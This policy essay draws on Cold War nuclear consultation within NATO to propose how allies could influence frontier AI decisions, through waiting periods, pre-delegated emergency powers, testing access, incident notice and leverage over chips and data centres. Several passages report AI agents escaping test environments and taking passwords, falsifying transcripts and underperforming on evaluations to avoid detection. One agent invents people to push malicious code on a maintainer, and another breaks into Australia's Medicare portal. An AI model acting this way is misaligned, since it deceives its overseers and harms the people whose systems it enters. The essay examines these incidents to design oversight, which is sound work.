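Faster AI progress could disrupt standing rules more than it disrupts consultation on each model. NATO agreed provisional guidelines on the first use of nuclear weapons in 1969 but did not complete its general guidelines until 1986. In 1974 allied officials began to study how NATO should tell an enemy about a coming nuclear strike, and they still had no formal procedure after an exercise in 1983. At that rate, allies would finish writing rules for AI long after companies had withdrawn the models that prompted them. Rules about what AI may be used for would stay relevant longer, because a promise not to let AI choose human targets means much the same whichever model an army is using.

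Waiting periods could preserve some time for decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would make leading companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more powerful.

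Both waits would be useful to allies because they would start before the model is put to its most consequential internal use, so they could cover an internal prototype as well as a product for sale. Governments could easily exchange views within 14 days, but they might struggle to test a model properly in that time. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and could end it, whereas a company could not drop a legally required wait when a competitor caught up.

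The longer wait could use up between a sixth and a half of the lead that Anthropic expected its Mythos model to have. Somebody would also have to decide which models count as "much stronger", and a company in a hurry would have a reason to say that its latest model does not.

Delays by a single company do little to slow the field. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to slow AI everywhere, but it matters less for consultation, which needs only a pause before a particular decision. The law would also have to create a duty to tell allies when the waiting period begins, since a waiting period alone does not include one.

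### Authority agreed in advance

When a decision must be made too fast for consultation, allies can give their views on the rules beforehand. John Foster Dulles told NATO's Council in April 1954 that consultation would sometimes take too long, so the allies should "seek understanding in advance of the measures to be taken". Pre-delegation can put such an understanding into practice if the allies agree on when a subordinate may act and what the subordinate may do.

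Canada obtained limits on when its authorisation could be bypassed. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) describes Canada's 1963 agreement with the United States on American warheads in Canada. Both governments had to authorise the warheads' use, with consultation beforehand "where practical". In 1965 they listed emergencies in which the commander of NORAD, their joint air defence organisation, could act without Canadian authorisation. One was a Soviet attack on North America or on another NATO ally.

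In the early 1950s, Canadian officials were already willing to forgo consultation or notice if the Soviet Union attacked North America or a NATO member. But they had strong reservations when the Americans asked for the same freedom after an attack on American forces anywhere in the world, because they feared that a war in Asia would spread. They were willing to give up their say only where they expected to agree with Washington.

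In 1983 the United States was about to base cruise missiles in Britain, on vehicles that would leave their bases and disperse so that an attack could not destroy them all. American officials wanted commanders to be able to move the missiles without asking, since moving a missile protects it and does not fire it. British officials wanted the prime minister to agree first, but accepted that the Supreme Allied Commander could disperse the missiles on his own authority if a nuclear attack appeared imminent. The final agreement left dispersal to "agreed NATO procedures". Commanders could have called the missiles back after a false alarm, which made it safer to let them act alone.

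Allies could apply both limits to AI:

- A company could act without asking when its agents escape a test environment, by stopping the agents and cancelling any passwords they have taken.
- The American government could suspend a dangerous model at once, but would have to consult allies within three days if it wanted to keep the suspension in place.
- Nobody could disrupt computers in an allied country, or resume a test after a serious escape, without consulting the governments concerned first.

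The first rule, that any such escape ends the test, would probably have helped at OpenAI. Staff had traced the alert of 27 June to agents using the software store as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. Under the rule, they would have had to end the test. If the alarm had been false, OpenAI would have lost some days of testing.

The rule on resuming tests might have made less difference. By 7 July OpenAI had removed from new work the shared password that agents had been using, and had blocked the weaknesses it knew about. An honest account of these repairs could have reassured allies, and they might have agreed that testing should go on. The agents then used a different flaw, which nobody had known about.

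Pre-delegation also requires someone to judge whether an emergency exists, which was the weakness of the Athens Guidelines. With AI, allies could at least check that judgement afterwards, because computers keep records and, unlike after a nuclear war, allies would still be there to examine them. But the records may be unreliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Companies would need to store copies where agents could not reach them.

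A list of emergencies can also miss the one that happens. Few people drafting rules in 2025 would have thought to include a message board hidden in a software store. Rules that refer to results, such as an agent reaching a computer outside its test, are more likely to cover a new technique than rules that refer to specific techniques.

Permission to stop a model is less dangerous than permission to fire a missile, but it can still harm allies. A hospital that relies on an American model loses it whether or not the suspension is wise, and a government could use a vague emergency power to pressure an ally. These risks are the reason for the three-day limit in the second rule. Allies might also ask Washington to suspend only the dangerous function, where engineers can separate it from the rest of the model.

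The people who would use these powers have to practise using them. Kamp wants NATO to bring back exercises that include political decisions, and an exercise for AI would need company staff as well as ministers. OpenAI's on-call response staff advised against stopping the test in June, and 27 June was a Saturday.

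## Mechanisms that give allies a voice

Rules agreed in advance help allies only if the allies help write them. NATO and its members also used other ways to inform or influence decisions that most of them could not block. The table lists six, with the conditions each one needs.

| Mechanism | Nuclear precedent | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines agreed in advance | The 1969 guidelines on first use | Recognisable event; single decider |
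| Shared information | Briefings in the Nuclear Planning Group | No commercial stake |
| Allied staff placed inside | Allied officers in nuclear planning from 1963 | No commercial stake |
| Joint exercises | WINTEX-75 | Single decider |
| Notice of incidents | The bomber crash in Greenland in 1968 | Recognisable event; no commercial stake |
| Review afterwards | Reviews of NATO exercises | No commercial stake |

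None of the six mechanisms needs secure custody, because an ally can be heard without controlling every copy of a model. The ease of copying weights therefore does little to weaken them.

### How the allies wrote the 1969 guidelines

In December 1969 NATO's defence ministers adopted the Provisional Political Guidelines for the Initial Tactical Use of Nuclear Weapons. The guidelines covered NATO's first use of nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war.

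In late 1968 the Nuclear Planning Group asked two European allies, Britain and West Germany, to write the draft. Their defence ministers, Denis Healey and Gerhard Schröder, presented a paper in London the following May, and the group approved a revised text in Virginia that November. Its central idea was that NATO should first fire a small number of nuclear weapons to persuade Soviet leaders to stop, rather than to win the battle. West Germany had a direct interest in this, since winning a battle with nuclear weapons would have taken many more of them, and many would have landed on German soil.

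*The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO* (Lutsch, 2016) draws on declassified files and treats the drafting as a model of how consultation can reassure allies. The drafting exposed real disagreements, but governments without nuclear weapons learned about the problem and helped shape the compromise. Healey told the Nuclear Planning Group in 1969 that historians might wonder why front-line countries left vital decisions to those furthest from the battle. He thought the front-line countries would continue to do so if they had been "enabled to think the problem through in advance during peacetime" and had agreed in principle on what to do in an emergency.

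The guidelines gave allies a better way to object. A West German chancellor who disliked a proposed strike could now say that it went against guidelines the Americans had accepted. But the president could still ignore them, and they covered only the first use of nuclear weapons.

### What AI guidelines would contain

An AI version of these consultation mechanisms could combine capability thresholds, a short list of uses that need prior notice, and limits on what anyone may do without asking.

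| Rule | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Tests cannot rule out that a model can break into well-protected systems without human guidance | Allies meet within seven days, before the company's staff use the model for anything except testing |
| Prior notice | A government plans to let AI propose people as targets, or to send agents into networks in an allied country | Allies get 14 days' notice and may ask for a meeting |
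| Limit on pre-delegated action | An official or a company acts in an emergency without consulting | The authority lapses after three days, and allies get a written account within a week |

Companies already use thresholds like the first one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it. Allies could meet during that evaluation. OpenAI published its overview on 3 September, the day it launched the model, which was too late for allies to influence the launch.

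A threshold is less useful if tests can't reliably show whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI applies its own scale to its own models, and other companies use different scales. A model may also hide its capabilities. When OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it was able to underperform deliberately in evaluations without being caught. The trigger in the table is therefore a failure to rule out the capability, because proof could come too late.

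The list of uses has to be short, or allies would face the same backlog as a committee reviewing every change in access. These two uses are on it because they affect allies directly. A country whose soldiers fight beside Americans may share responsibility for how the coalition chooses its targets, and a country whose networks an agent enters may suffer the damage. Australia's policy of full knowledge and concurrence similarly requires consultation on new purposes but not on each task.

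Unlike the nuclear guidelines, AI guidelines would also have to bind companies. The president could order American agencies to follow them, but companies would have to sign up or be required by law to comply. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) mentions that AI companies recently signed a self-regulation agreement in Washington, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Guidelines can therefore be adapted from nuclear weapons to AI, but getting companies to sign may be easier than keeping them bound, because a company that signs voluntarily can also withdraw.

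### What Britain learns from early testing

NATO's members shared nuclear information under a formal agreement, renewed in 1964, but Washington still chose what to disclose. The closest AI equivalent is the work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. Paul Sandle of Reuters reports that the institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told him that this access gives Britain insight into frontier AI development.

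Developers let AISI, unlike customers, switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so it can measure what a model is able to do rather than what the company allows. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than earlier frontier models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

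Testing also shows how models behave when nobody has told them to misbehave. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July that the institute ran 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer refused.

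Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of those ten runs. The institute used it in 43 runs, so the rate was about one in five. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the conditions were permissive and some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But a government would want findings like this before its ministries adopt a model.

Such findings are more useful to allies before a model's general release, because attackers don't have the model yet. The company can still strengthen its safeguards, and British officials can warn hospitals and banks about the attacks the model makes easier.

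The institute also avoids much of the commercial problem with sharing information because it sells no models. Anthropic has less to fear from briefing it than from briefing a ministry that supports Mistral. But the access failed in September 2026 for another reason.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving the British institute access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first major model withheld from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Withholding the model could have been one company's decision at that point, since OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before launching it the same week.

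On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

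Accounts differ on how much Washington asked for. Stan describes a delay until American tests were complete. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a request not to share models with the institute until release. British testers may still find a flaw before the public gets the model if they only have to wait for the American tests, but not if they have to wait for the release.

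In practice, a delay can have the same effect as a ban. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies launched all three on 22 September, before the request became public, so by then it was too late to test them early.

It is also unclear what prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher attributes the decision to the White House's request, as does *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But Anthropic had released the model more than three weeks before Politico's story. Either the White House made the request well before anyone reported it, or Anthropic acted before being asked. An earlier request fits better with Anthropic's launch announcement, which mentioned coordinating with the US government on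 access for international partners.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after Narayan lobbied privately, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could again give the institute unreleased models. Reuters, Butcher and Kommersant all rely on the Telegraph's report, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions.

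Britain's early access to American models had depended on the goodwill of the companies and the tolerance of the White House, and neither was obliged to continue it. An agreement between the two governments did not prevent the interruption. According to AISI, the British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange experts. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, were still cooperating closely enough to publish a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Two months later Britain was losing its early access.

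Commentators disagreed about who lost most. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relied on the country's AI institute for more than two more years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that the British institute has more capacity overall than CAISI, so the United States was also losing useful testing. Chatham House had similarly argued in July that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation needed in a crisis such as a financial crash. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing.

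The nuclear comparison still holds for information sharing, because Washington also decided which nuclear secrets to disclose. The October reversal was even a small success for allied voice, since a minister with no power to compel anyone apparently changed American policy within weeks. There is no public record of what Britain offered in return, if anything, but an ally without a testing institute would have had less to offer.

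Allies could strengthen the arrangement without asking for a veto. The United States could promise to give them at least ten working days to test a model after US tests end and before the model is released, and to give a written reason whenever it wanted a model withheld. Britain could also pass on more of what it learns. The institute agreed in May to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, though companies would probably object if it shared details of unreleased models.

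### Allied staff and joint exercises

Allied officers who are present during planning can notice things that reports leave out. At their Ottawa meeting in May 1963, NATO's ministers agreed that allied officers should take a larger part in nuclear planning at the Supreme Commander's headquarters and help coordinate plans at Omaha, Nebraska, where the Americans chose targets for their long-range weapons. The officers could ask questions and send what they learned to their own governments, but the US president kept the authority to fire.

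An AI version could place allied experts at CAISI, where they would help design tests and see results as they arrived. The American government has been expanding that testing, and Euronews' *Tech giants agree to US government AI testing* (2026) reports that companies including Microsoft agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate their models. The 2024 agreement between the two institutes already provides for exchanging experts, so placing them at CAISI would need little new diplomacy. Placing officials inside a company would be harder, because they would see trade secrets and information that could move its share price.

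Either group could lose access overnight. The June directive would have locked out a British expert on secondment just when the British government most needed to know what was happening. Allied staff are therefore a dependable mechanism only if Washington exempts them from such orders in advance.

Exercises are easier to arrange because the organisers can invent the emergency, and using a fictional AI model avoids exposing any company's secrets. But the people who would make the real decision need to take part. WINTEX-75 suffered because several governments sent stand-ins. An AI exercise would involve more people, since it would need a company's on-call engineers as well as ministers.

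Current joint work on AI covers testing but not decision-making. IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI* reports that the US and UK institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. In July 2025 the British institute described an international exercise in testing AI agents for cyber threats, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. These exercises help experts agree on how to measure a model, but nobody practises telephoning a minister or deciding whether to shut a model down.

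A useful exercise could start with a 2:42 a.m. email from an American company reporting that one of its AI agents has broken into a government website. The organisers would time how long the news took to reach the head of government. Australia has already learned how long this takes from a real incident.

### Notice of incidents: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent was an internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

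Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then broke into the Medicare portal at about four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in California.)

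OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

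| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| Email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

A duty to tell the affected government within a day of discovery would have cut about four weeks from this delay, and a phone line staffed at night would have cut much of the last nine days. Only better monitoring would have shortened the first and longest stage, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

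The delay also left Australian ministers poorly informed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post drawing on press reports, says that acting prime minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman earlier in September and that Altman did not mention the breach. Albanese complained to Altman that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce to investigate, and Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

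OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its September email said that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. According to EconoTimes, the company later said that the model had obtained some. Although the error gives some reason to wait for certainty, it is also an argument for sending a first notice quickly and correcting it later, since the Australians could have changed their passwords while OpenAI was still investigating.

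The British institute, which had no customers to lose by disclosing it, acted much faster after its own incident in July. It stopped all the test runs within an hour of the first security alert, warned the software platform GitHub before publishing its report, and contacted others affected. But its monitoring also had a gap, because its agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before anyone noticed.

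A nuclear accident is usually harder to miss than an incident like the Medicare breach. In January 1968, an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the ice near Thule, Greenland, close to a large air base, and scattered radioactive material. Greenland was Danish territory, and Danish scientists soon joined the Americans in the clean-up. In the Medicare breach, by contrast, the victim did not know about the breach, and only employees of the company responsible could have told it.

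For the same reason, the duty to report has to fall on the developer. Butcher reports that Britain plans stricter rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches, but operators can report only what they notice. According to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, though this helps an ally only if Washington passes the report on.

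An allied agreement could require the developer to tell both Washington and the affected government within 24 hours of finding that an AI agent has reached a computer outside its authorised task. Each government would name an office that answers at any hour, and the developer would send corrections as it learned more. Incident notification would still work on these terms, and the legal duty would mean that allies no longer had to rely on a company to volunteer bad news about itself.

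### Review afterwards

NATO's allies could review their nuclear exercises but never had a nuclear strike to study, whereas with AI they would have real incidents. Reviewing one incident can also uncover others. OpenAI's review of an incident involving Hugging Face, for example, led it to another involving Medicare.

The main difficulty is deciding who conducts the review. A company that investigates itself has a commercial reason to find little, and an outside investigator that depends on the company's permission can see only what the company provides. The British institute said it intended to have METR independently review its July incident. In October the institute published its own study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. An allied agreement could require both an internal and an independent review after any serious incident, and let the affected government choose one of the outside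 investigators.

Allies could review decisions as well as accidents. Once a year, American officials could explain what advice allies gave on model releases, which of it they followed and why they rejected the rest. Australia's arrangement at Pine Gap has no publicly known review of this kind. Review doesn't have to be quick or left to one person, and AI's records make it more useful than it was for nuclear weapons.

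### Whether voice only legitimises the lead state's choice

An allied government may be worse off if Washington consults it and then ignores its views than if Washington never consults it at all. Its voters may hold it responsible for the result because it took part in the meetings, and American officials can say that they consulted their allies. Some Danish officials were wary of nuclear consultation in the 1950s for this reason.

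Even the case for nuclear consultation partly supports the objection. Lutsch recommends consultation chiefly to assure allies, which means keeping them confident in an arrangement that leaves them dependent. Healey's explanation of why front-line countries would accept that arrangement can be read the same way. In May 2026 the senior officials who advise the Nuclear Planning Group called consultation a "cornerstone" of nuclear policy (NATO 2026), although it gives no ally the power to prevent a strike.

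Allied governments have changed American policy through consultation, so it was not only for show. British and West German officials wrote the first draft of the 1969 guidelines. Lutsch writes that the same two governments later pushed a reluctant United States to agree to put new Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe, which NATO decided to do in 1979.

Allied consultation has also clearly failed at times. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation, after the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had defended it against much of his own party. In 2009 a new German government promised to seek the removal of the remaining American nuclear weapons from its territory. The allies discussed the question over the next few years, and the weapons stayed.

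Allies succeeded in influencing policy and deployments, where they had years to argue and something to contribute, such as a draft or a place to put the missiles. Their influence over a decision to use nuclear weapons was never tested, because no such decision arose. Allies also do not always urge restraint. In 1979 they asked for more missiles, and Lutsch thinks that allies often want Washington to run greater risks than it would choose. Allies worried about abandonment could likewise use a say over AI to demand that a dangerous model be released sooner.

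Allies would not gain a veto by refusing to take part, and they would usually be left with no say at all. Britain's institute could not stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5.1, but without early access it could not tell anyone beforehand what the model might do.

Allies can reduce the risk of lending their names to decisions they oppose by keeping the right to object in public. American officials had a serious argument against open disagreement over nuclear use, because it might have encouraged a Soviet attack. That argument applies somewhat to military uses of AI, but much less to a model release, where a public objection would give an enemy no reason to think an attack might go unanswered. Confidentiality terms could still prevent an ally from objecting publicly. Australia was able to publish its record of the Medicare breach because the emails were in its own files. A government that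 learns everything from an American company under a secrecy agreement might not be free to publish even its objections.

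## Mechanisms that let allies block a decision

An ally's public objection may not stop a decision. During the Cold War, a few allied governments could block some uses of nuclear weapons, at least on paper, usually because the United States needed their land, crews or equipment to fire the weapons.

### The consent clause of 1943

The first and broadest veto rested only on a promise. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Under the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent". A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials. The two leaders thought combining their scientists and resources would produce a bomb sooner. In return, Churchill let the American president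 decide what share of any postwar commercial benefits Britain would get.

American officials told the British before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and the British did not object. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, it is debatable whether an objection would have changed the decision.

The clause lasted less than five years. American officials negotiated it away in January 1948, in talks that also covered uranium. *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), prepared for a congressional committee, explains the result. Britain had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons, which the Americans wanted for their bomb programme, and the cabinet had instructed British negotiators not to ship any of it. The Americans argued that nobody in the West could feel secure if a shortage held back their bomb production. Britain gave up most of the stockpile, and the United States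 also got the Belgian Congo's entire output for two years. Lovett also welcomed the removal of the "embarrassing political provisions".

Britain had something the United States needed to make bombs, but it was hard for Britain to withhold it because it relied on those bombs.

### Bases, missiles and roads

Britain regained a narrower right because American bombers used its airfields. President Truman had refused to put his private promise of consultation in writing. But according to the National Security Archive, his administration could not refuse when the British government asked for a say over the bombers at British bases. In January 1952 the two governments announced that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", in light of the circumstances at the time.

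The reference to circumstances left the United States free to retaliate quickly after a surprise attack. Otherwise, the president and the prime minister were to speak personally and decide together. The right applied only to British territory until 1965, when the two governments extended it to American forces in British waters, including those around Bermuda. American officials noted that it did not cover their NATO forces anywhere else. Francis Pym, the defence secretary, told parliament that the arrangements for the bases were separate from the Athens promise to consult allies (Hansard 1980).

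Italy had a physical veto over the 30 Jupiter missiles that the United States stationed there from 1960 to 1963 under a dual key (Nuti, 2011, *Italy's Nuclear Choices*). Italians manned the missiles and Americans kept the warheads, so neither could fire alone. This also helped the Italian government at home. The Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* from January 1958 notes that Italian crews would let a minister describe the missiles' use as "entirely subject to Italian control". According to the Italian institute IAI, the government later assured the public that its consent would be necessary.

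Italy then asked for the same right over the other American nuclear weapons on its soil. In a telegram published by the National Security Archive, the State Department told its embassy in Rome to talk the Italians out of it, but Washington agreed to the request in January 1962.

Italy's ambassador to NATO predicted in 1958 that this influence would not last. He thought Italy mattered most to Washington while the Americans needed launching sites in Europe, and would matter less once they had missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from the United States. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters from Turkey and, by extension, from Italy. Only nine American officials knew of the deal at the time, according to the Wilson Center. Italy's key let it block a launch but gave it no say over the missiles' removal. Washington offered to replace the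 Jupiters with missiles on Polaris submarines (National Security Archive), which needed no Italian crews.

Norway had less to withhold when it asked in 1960 for a right to approve nuclear strikes on its territory. It did not allow nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime, so the strikes would have come from somewhere else, and NATO's commander could decline to guarantee that right. West Germany had the same difficulty with France. From 1974 France had short-range Pluton missiles that would probably have landed in West Germany, and it could fire them from French soil without German help. Bonn sought a promise of consultation for more than a decade before President François Mitterrand gave one in 1986.

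Countries that hosted American cruise missiles in the 1980s had a less formal veto. British ministers considered asking for a dual key in 1983 but decided against it, partly because it would imply that they had lost confidence in Washington. But crews were supposed to drive the missiles to firing areas outside their bases, which required the host country's cooperation. A 1985 US Senate report concluded that the hosts had "an effective potential veto". It was only potential because crews could fire from inside the base if necessary.

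Hosting nuclear weapons did not always give an ally a veto over their use. In the 1950s the West German and Italian governments let the Americans store nuclear weapons on their territory without asking how they might be used, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. West Germany later claimed an effective veto over firing from or onto German territory, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, but its written agreements gave it less. One from 1971 required the British prime minister to consult the chancellor before releasing British weapons stored in West Germany, but did not require the chancellor's consent. West Germany wanted the weapons there for its own defence, so it could hardly threaten to send them away.

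### Why nobody adopted a vote

Klaus Knorr's voting scheme of February 1963 was meant to give allies a formal share in the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was designed for a proposed NATO force of medium-range missiles and, in wartime, required a majority vote among five allies.

The rule required three votes out of five, so no single government could block the use of nuclear weapons. This addressed the American worry about fifteen vetoes. But the two nuclear powers could also lose the vote, and the rule gave little protection to a threatened ally. West Germany could have voted against a strike on its own territory and lost, and an ally outside the five would have had no vote.

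General Lauris Norstad, who had just retired as NATO's commander, had suggested a similar arrangement a month earlier in *Address given by General Norstad to the Atlantic Council* (1963). The United States, Britain and France would form a small executive group, perhaps with West Germany or two rotating members. In an emergency, the group would decide by majority if its members could not agree. An outvoted government could hold back its own forces, but weapons it had already made available to other countries' forces would stay available.

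Norstad also wanted the country that supplied the warheads to keep physical custody of them. If Britain and France had outvoted the United States, American soldiers would have had to hand American warheads to, say, a Belgian crew against the president's wishes. Nobody could rely on them to do that, so the vote would have had little effect. William MacAskill's plan for a jointly owned AGI project also depends on votes, and it includes foreign data centres and kill switches because votes alone might not be honoured.

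### What allies hold that a frontier model needs

If a veto depends on something the lead state needs, allies could withhold several things. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Input | Main allied holders | How soon a cut-off would hurt | Could the United States replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sites | Any host country | Within hours, at that site | Yes, if other sites have room; otherwise it takes months or years to build |
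| Machines for making advanced chips | The Netherlands | Months for spare parts and repairs; a year or more for new machines | Not for many years |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan | Weeks or months, as stocks run down | Partly, from factories in America |
| Memory chips | South Korea | Weeks or months | Partly, from the American firm Micron |
| Energy | Countries with spare electricity | At once, but only for data centres on their own grids | Yes, over several years |
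| Skilled staff | Britain, Canada and others | Months or years | Partly, with other staff and AI agents |

The Dutch company ASML holds the strongest of these positions. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, as Chatham House explains in a study of how middle powers can gain influence over AI. Even if its exports stopped, AI models would keep running on the chips already in American data centres, and chip factories could go on using the machines they have until parts wore out.

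An allied cut-off of chips would hurt American companies by slowing their growth. Suppose the companies are doubling their stock of chips every year when allies cut off all new ones. They would have 71 per cent of the chips they would otherwise have had after six months, 50 per cent after a year, and 25 per cent after two years. A cut-off could therefore delay the next AI model considerably, but it would have almost no effect on how an army uses the present one unless Washington gave way under the pressure.

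Leicht would use these inputs only to protect a hypothetical allied project to build a frontier model. If Washington stopped the American chipmaker Nvidia from selling to the project, the allies would restrict supplies of chip-making machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries took part, memory chips. He calls this threat a "coercion shield". The allies would aim it partly at Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and has influence in Washington. To comply, the US government would only have to let a sale go ahead. It would be much harder to use the threat to make Washington stop using a model in a war.

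Allies would also have to stay united under pressure. Leicht doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, and expects Washington to offer individual members a better deal. In an interview with Reed (2026), he warned that Washington could also retaliate in other areas, with tariffs or by withholding intelligence from Europeans. The Netherlands could act without other allies, but it would then face any retaliation alone. ASML's machines also contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego.

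Forethought goes further and suggests that allies be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China rather than to the United States if Washington denies them frontier AI. It concedes that politicians would not consider this now. Washington would answer, as it did in 1948, that weakening America leaves its allies less safe. Taiwan, which fears a Chinese attack, would find that especially hard to dismiss.

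Staff give allies less leverage than machines do, because a democratic government cannot order its engineers home from California. It can, however, try to keep its companies from being sold abroad. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British firm DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss, and wants governments to have the power to block such sales. Keeping engineers may also become less valuable. Leicht expects most of the workers at a frontier developer in 2027 to be AI agents.

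### Hosting in return for access

A data centre is the closest AI equivalent to an airfield in Suffolk. Like Leicht, Forethought recommends that allies host data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. It adds that sites abroad would strengthen AI companies' position in a dispute with Washington. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates, which used its money, energy and location to get access to advanced models. The country was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme.

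The guarantee itself would be fragile. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users wherever they were, and a local data centre would not have exempted them. Chatham House advises hosts to specify in writing when a partner may suspend the arrangement. Written terms would help in a commercial dispute but not against a government order, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government.

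The host does control the site. It can cut the power within hours, without waiting for a particular event or knowing exactly what the model is doing. But the company probably has copies of the model elsewhere, which limits the effect of a shutdown.

How much the host can disrupt depends on how much spare computing power the company has. If 10 per cent of the company's capacity is idle and a country that hosts 5 per cent shuts everything down, the company can move all the work elsewhere. If the country hosts 30 per cent, the company would be short by at least 20 per cent of its total capacity until it built more. Even then, the company would decide which work to drop, and it would probably cut off free users before the Pentagon.

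A host could still ask for something like the British joint decision of 1952. Both governments would have to agree before anyone could use the site for certain purposes, such as choosing targets. The United States could do that work at home, just as it could always have sent bombers from somewhere other than Britain. But the host would avoid taking part in a war it opposed, and an enemy would have less reason to attack the site. To enforce the agreement, the host would need its own staff inside, because it can't tell from electricity use whether a model is analysing crop yields or air defences.

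A host country should also settle the terms before construction starts. American companies want foreign sites partly because they are short of electricity at home, and once they have enough, the host's importance will fall, as Italy's did.

### Data centres that allies could disable

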